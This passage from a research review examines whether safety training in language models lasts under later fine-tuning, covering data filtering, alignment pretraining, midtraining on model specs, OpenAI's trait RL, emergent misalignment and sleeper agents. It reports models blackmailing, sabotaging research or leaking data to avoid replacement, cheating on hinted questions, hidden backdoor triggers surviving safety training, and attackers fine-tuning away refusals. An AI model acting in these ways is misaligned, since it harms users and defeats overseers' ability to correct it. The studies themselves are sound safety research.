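*Deep Ignorance* compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, pre-trained on 550 billion tokens with and without documents on the restricted topics. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a final stage. On a multiple-choice test of the restricted knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and one filtered model scored 33.9%. On general knowledge, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%, respectively.

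The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier defences added after pre-training had usually failed within a few hundred. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that uses representation rerouting.

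Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The team points out that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and expects good training data to be harder for an attacker to get. The models could also use restricted information that appeared in the prompt. When the team combined fine-tuning with such prompts, every defence failed, including filtering together with circuit breaking.

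Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes whether the model outputs it, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal behaviour. If the model was pre-trained on filtered data, the attacker has to train it on the missing facts. This probably explains most of the difference in durability, and it means the 10,000-step result is weak evidence of how long a refusal would last.

The team checked this on two of Maini and colleagues' small models, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After five epochs of training on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. The team thinks this is because filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as a willingness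 to help with a harmful request.

The team also tried combining filtering with training on documents that contained false information about the restricted topics. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing the answers.

Li, Tang and colleagues also warn in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something unsafe. They insert short comments on safety throughout the pre-training text so that the model learns to assess what it has just read.

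### A small dose near the end

Sam and colleagues' results suggest that safety data should come fairly early, but a second test of timing suggests that it can come very late. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Pre-training data contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant may imitate those systems.

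Researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and, for some of them, made about 1% of the training data synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. The models then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The model trained without the added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On topics that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

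All the models then had the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples in SFT and 26,000 in DPO. Under a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. The later safety training did not eliminate this difference, perhaps because it dealt mainly with harmful requests from users and not with an AI's own misconduct.

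To test timing, Tice and colleagues added the documents either throughout training or only in the final 1%.

| | Throughout | Final 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | about 5.5 billion tokens | about 0.5 billion tokens |
| Bad choices after post-training | 13.2% | 15.2% |

Using eleven times as much data and starting much earlier improved the result by only two points. Each version was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. Starting earlier with more data therefore helped much less here than in Sam and colleagues' fine-tuning test, though the two studies measured different behaviour.

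The added documents reduced average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on documents about AI systems that behave badly. Before post-training, this model chose the bad action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model, but after post-training it did so less often than the ordinary model. The model trained on good examples became slightly worse during post-training. These shifts resemble rebound, but the model trained on good examples was still clearly the best, while in Ji and colleagues' experiment the models with the most positive training ended up worst.

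The benefit of the good documents survived later benign fine-tuning, but the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. Like much ordinary safety training, these early documents helped more against accidental damage than against harmful data.

### Training on the reasons

Developers can also add a stage between pre-training and post-training, often called midtraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used this stage to teach models the contents of a model spec, a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave.

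In one experiment, the reasons a model learned before fine-tuning changed how it generalised from the fine-tuning data. The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, one based on affordability and the other on American values. They trained a separate Llama model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The affordability model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

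They then tested models acting as a company's email assistant. The model finds out that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by causing harm, such as by leaking company data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without midtraining, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%.

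More fine-tuning could partly replace midtraining. When Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 examples to 80,000, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero with or without midtraining, as long as the examples included reasoning. With midtraining, the model needed only about a tenth as many fine-tuning examples to achieve similar results.

They also found that explaining rules helped more than making them more detailed. They compared three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, another also had the reasons for them, and a third had enough detailed sub-rules to match the length of the one with reasons. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the reasons.

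*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in 22% of tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the answers also explained the AI's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

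A dataset of 3 million tokens did just as well as the one with 85 million. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The smaller dataset also improved behaviour more on a broader set of tests, which suggests that the model learned something less tied to particular scenarios.

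These results show how widely good behaviour spreads, but not how long it lasts. Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment is a reason for caution, since their largest model kept endorsing a charter that it had mostly stopped following. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitution documents survived later RL in a smaller Claude model. But that RL also rewarded harmless behaviour, so a model could pass this test and still lose its good behaviour quickly if someone trained it to do harm.

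## Reinforcement learning on good character: OpenAI's persistence tests

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a harder test of good behaviour than Kutasov and colleagues had. They used RL to train a model in traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then tried to make it behave badly, first with prompts and then by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice.

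The model held up better than its comparison model in both tests. This is the strongest evidence from a leading laboratory that more safety training can make good behaviour more durable. But the comparison model in the fine-tuning test had not been through any RL, a serious flaw that the team acknowledges.

### Fifteen traits in a twentieth of the data

The team defined fifteen traits. Truthfulness, for instance, means making the strongest claim the evidence supports. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown and not manipulating the people in charge. A few traits have more to do with competence than with ethics, such as fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer. For each trait, a language model wrote realistic conversations in which behaving well is difficult, set in fields such as health, law and engineering. It also wrote grading criteria for each conversation.

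One model then went through RL with 5% of its data from these conversations and 95% from OpenAI's standard mixture. A second model started from the same point and used the same compute, but trained only on the standard mixture. The experiment therefore compares some trait training with none, and does not show the effect of raising that share to 10% or 20%.

On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the other model 0.406. It also did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, which covered areas such as deception, cheating on tasks and medical safety. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the trait-trained model did significantly worse on three tests. The error bars reflect variation among test samples, not among repeated training runs.

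The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when the team rewarded character traits, but on none when the team used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. The effect also extended to other subjects, as a model trained only on health conversations did better on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of cheating at coding.

The trait-trained model's refusal rate rose, though, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the team compared only the cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was only 0.06. The gain was close to zero on the tests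 of scheming and deceptive reasoning, so refusals may account for much of the improvement there.

### Telling the model to be a bad doctor

In the first persistence test, the team started each conversation with a description of a persona (a character for the model to play). One persona gave misleading and overconfident medical guidance, another gave mental health responses that OpenAI prohibits, and a third was a careful, helpful medical adviser. The table shows average scores on five health and mental health tests.

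| Persona prompt | Standard RL | Trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Prohibited mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the standard model's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The trait-trained model also started higher, so it looks more durable whether one measures the drop or the final score. In many of the earlier dose experiments, those two measures led to different conclusions.

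Both models improved by about 0.09 with the helpful persona, so the trait-trained model still responded to persona prompts. It selectively resisted the harmful ones, which is what a developer would want.

The comparison is fair in that both models had the same amount of RL. However, the test was fairly favourable to the model trained on the trait data, because health was one of the fields in that data and the team had asked for conversations that included adversarial framing. The model may already have practised resisting this kind of pressure. A prompt also doesn't change the weights, so this result provides little evidence about brittleness under further training.

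### How bad advice spreads

The second test relied on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow fine-tuning task to unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues replicated the result by fine-tuning OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on the same kind of code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of open-ended prompts unrelated to programming. One model fine-tuned on insecure code responded to "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting expired medications.

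A common explanation is that a language model learns many personas from its pre-training text, and post-training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on bad advice may then make a harmful persona more prominent, and that persona also behaves badly in other situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues hoped the reverse could also happen, with good behaviour spreading from a limited set of examples. Their evidence for a shared trait behind different tests is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment tests had an average correlation of 0.107, though this is more than chance would produce.

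The spread is partly predictable from the model as it was before the narrow fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that, in all twelve settings tested, models misbehaved more on prompts that the base model represented as similar to the fine-tuning prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A model's earlier training may therefore affect how far bad behaviour spreads.

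### After fine-tuning on bad medical advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the trait-trained model and a model without RL to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They report using the same fine-tuning data and compute for both. HealthBench grades answers to medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and HealthBench Professional uses real chats with clinicians. The other three tests in the table cover behaviour outside medicine.

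| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after trait RL | Second fall as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 | 89% |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Alignment Questions | 0.46 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 | 59% |

The trait-trained model learned the bad medical behaviour almost as well as the other model, at least on HealthBench, but the behaviour spread much less to other subjects. This counts against the idea that heavy training had made the model harder to change in general, as in loss of plasticity. A model equally resistant to every kind of change should have similar percentages in every row, but here they range from 15% to 89%.

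The argument is not conclusive, because medical harm and broader misalignment may not grow at the same rate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. A model that learns slightly more slowly could therefore show much less misalignment at the end of a fixed run. The trait-trained model was slightly behind on both medical tests, so some of its advantage might disappear with longer fine-tuning. Comparing the two models at points where their HealthBench scores had fallen equally would settle this.

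### Was it the traits or just the RL?

The two models differed in more than the trait data. One had a full run of RL, 95% of it on OpenAI's standard mixture, while the other had no RL at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the result could mean that high-compute RL of any kind entrenches good behaviour, and they call the evidence preliminary.

The missing control is the standard RL model from the prompt test. It had a matching amount of RL but no trait data, so fine-tuning it on the same medical advice would help distinguish between the two explanations. If its Misalignment score also fell by only about 0.08, the traits would explain little of the result. The model trained on the same conversations with generic rewards would be a useful second control.

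Other research gives some reason to doubt that RL alone makes safety durable. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* used ordinary RL to make a Mistral model and a Qwen model safer, with 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Both models became less safe after fine-tuning on everyday instructions or school maths. However, this was a tiny amount of RL by OpenAI's standards, and far heavier training might still make safety more durable.

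The paper's alternative method suggests why ordinary RL can be fragile. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward $\mathbb{E}[r]$, whereas this method approximately maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

where $\rho$ is the KL divergence that later fine-tuning might produce. The second term penalises inconsistency. With $\rho = 0.02$, a model whose rewards average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.30 scores 0.84. A model that averages 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.87, so the method prefers it despite its lower average. A model that usually behaves well but sometimes behaves very badly gives later training more bad behaviour to amplify.

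In a maths version of the experiment, both methods reached 73.0% accuracy on a standard test. After fine-tuning on computer code, accuracy fell to 42.3% for the model trained with ordinary RL and to 64.5% for the best model trained with the alternative method.

### How far RL and SFT move a model

RL could still make safety last longer than SFT does, because it tends to change a model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same level of skill on the new task, the RL models kept more of their older abilities than the SFT models. They also stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence, even though the RL had no KL penalty.

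The reason is that RL learns from the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and has two correct ones, B at 30% and C at 10%. RL that rewards any correct answer tends to scale up B and C together, to 75% and 25%. SFT on a dataset in which the answer is always C pushes C towards 100%. Both models are then always right, but their divergences from the starting model are

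$$D_{\text{RL}} = 0.75\log\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0.10} \approx 0.92, \qquad D_{\text{SFT}} = \log\frac{1}{0.10} \approx 2.30.$$

The RL figure is the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-right model closest to the starting model.

They then checked whether this distance, measured as KL divergence on the new task, explained the forgetting. In a small image-recognition network, it predicted forgetting almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is perfect), whichever training method was used. In the language models, the fit was weaker ($R^2 = 0.71$). SFT on answers chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage comes from the answers the model trains on, not from RL itself.

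The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well in the small network. Weighting that change by Fisher information, as in the quadratic formula for safety loss, raised $R^2$ only to 0.58. This is another reason to be cautious about predicting lost safety from sharpness at the starting point.

*RL's Razor* measures how well a model keeps its old abilities while it learns something new. Its result implies that safety training by RL should do less damage than SFT to what the model already knows, including any earlier safety training. That might help explain OpenAI's result, if trait RL builds on earlier safety training that a short SFT run on refusals would partly replace. But *RL's Razor* doesn't show that the newly learned behaviour lasts longer. A model that has moved only a little from its unsafe starting point might even need less change to return to it.

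*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes closer to testing durability. A behaviour learned through SFT survived later training better when the SFT data also included some of the model's own outputs. This suggests that training on a model's own outputs may help a behaviour last, even without RL.

Whether later training uses RL or SFT also matters. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that RL on tasks with checkable answers left safety almost unchanged, while SFT made models clearly more harmful. A customer who adapts a model with that kind of RL is therefore less likely to damage its safety by accident. But if the reward targets the model's refusals, even a small change to the model can do a lot of damage. *Bait* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful RL, reports that several studies found such RL more destructive than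 harmful SFT, partly because it leaves the model's abilities intact.

### Sleeper agents and what came after

Bad behaviour can also persist through further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this hidden behaviour could survive SFT, RL from human feedback and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to remove it. Sometimes the adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer even though the hidden behaviour remained.

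This contrasts surprisingly with refusals, which ten harmful examples can largely remove. The trigger probably explains much of the difference. An attacker who wants to remove refusals knows which behaviour to train against, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger trains on prompts where the model already behaves well, which does little to change the hidden behaviour.

He and colleagues studied the easier case in which the developer has already found the problem. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, which raised its rate of following such hints from 26.1% to 70.3%. SFT on 1,000 questions that contained hints, paired with honest answers, cut the rate to 5.9%. So a behaviour tied to a trigger is not especially hard to suppress once the trigger is in the training data. (These models had learned a simple form of cheating,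 which may be easier to remove than deliberate deception.)

They then tried to bring the bad behaviour back, both in this model and in the one with emergent misalignment from insecure code. One of their training methods was PEARL, a form of RL that often starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. PEARL applies the idea behind Qi, Panda and colleagues' safety recovery examples to RL. The table gives the rate of bad behaviour before and after retraining on the original bad data.

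| Method used to suppress the behaviour | Cheating, before → after 2,000 examples | Broad misalignment, before → after 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% → 35.5% | 3.8% → 14.8% |
| Ordinary RL | 6.6% → 36.3% | 3.2% → 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% → 21.8% | 1.0% → under 2% |

SFT and RL started almost level on broad misalignment, but much more of the misalignment came back after SFT. This supports the idea that RL can make good behaviour more durable, and it involves the same kind of failure as OpenAI's medical test. But the RL run began with a round of SFT, so this isn't a pure comparison of the two methods. RL had no advantage on cheating, and in a smaller Qwen model, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

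After ordinary RL without any SFT, that smaller model still cheated 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell to 25.1%. A short round of SFT beforehand fixed the cheating by giving RL some good answers to reinforce. PEARL's advantage similarly seems to come from the situations it trains on, since ordinary RL still did worse than PEARL on broad misalignment when given the same total number of sampled answers.

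Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that a method for entrenching good personas might also cause "lock-in" of undesired ones. Their model's corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468, but that score measures how the model responds to correction in conversation. A developer who finds a flaw after release will usually correct it with more training. The team tested fine-tuning only with harmful data, so it is unknown whether a model trained this way would also resist corrective fine-tuning.
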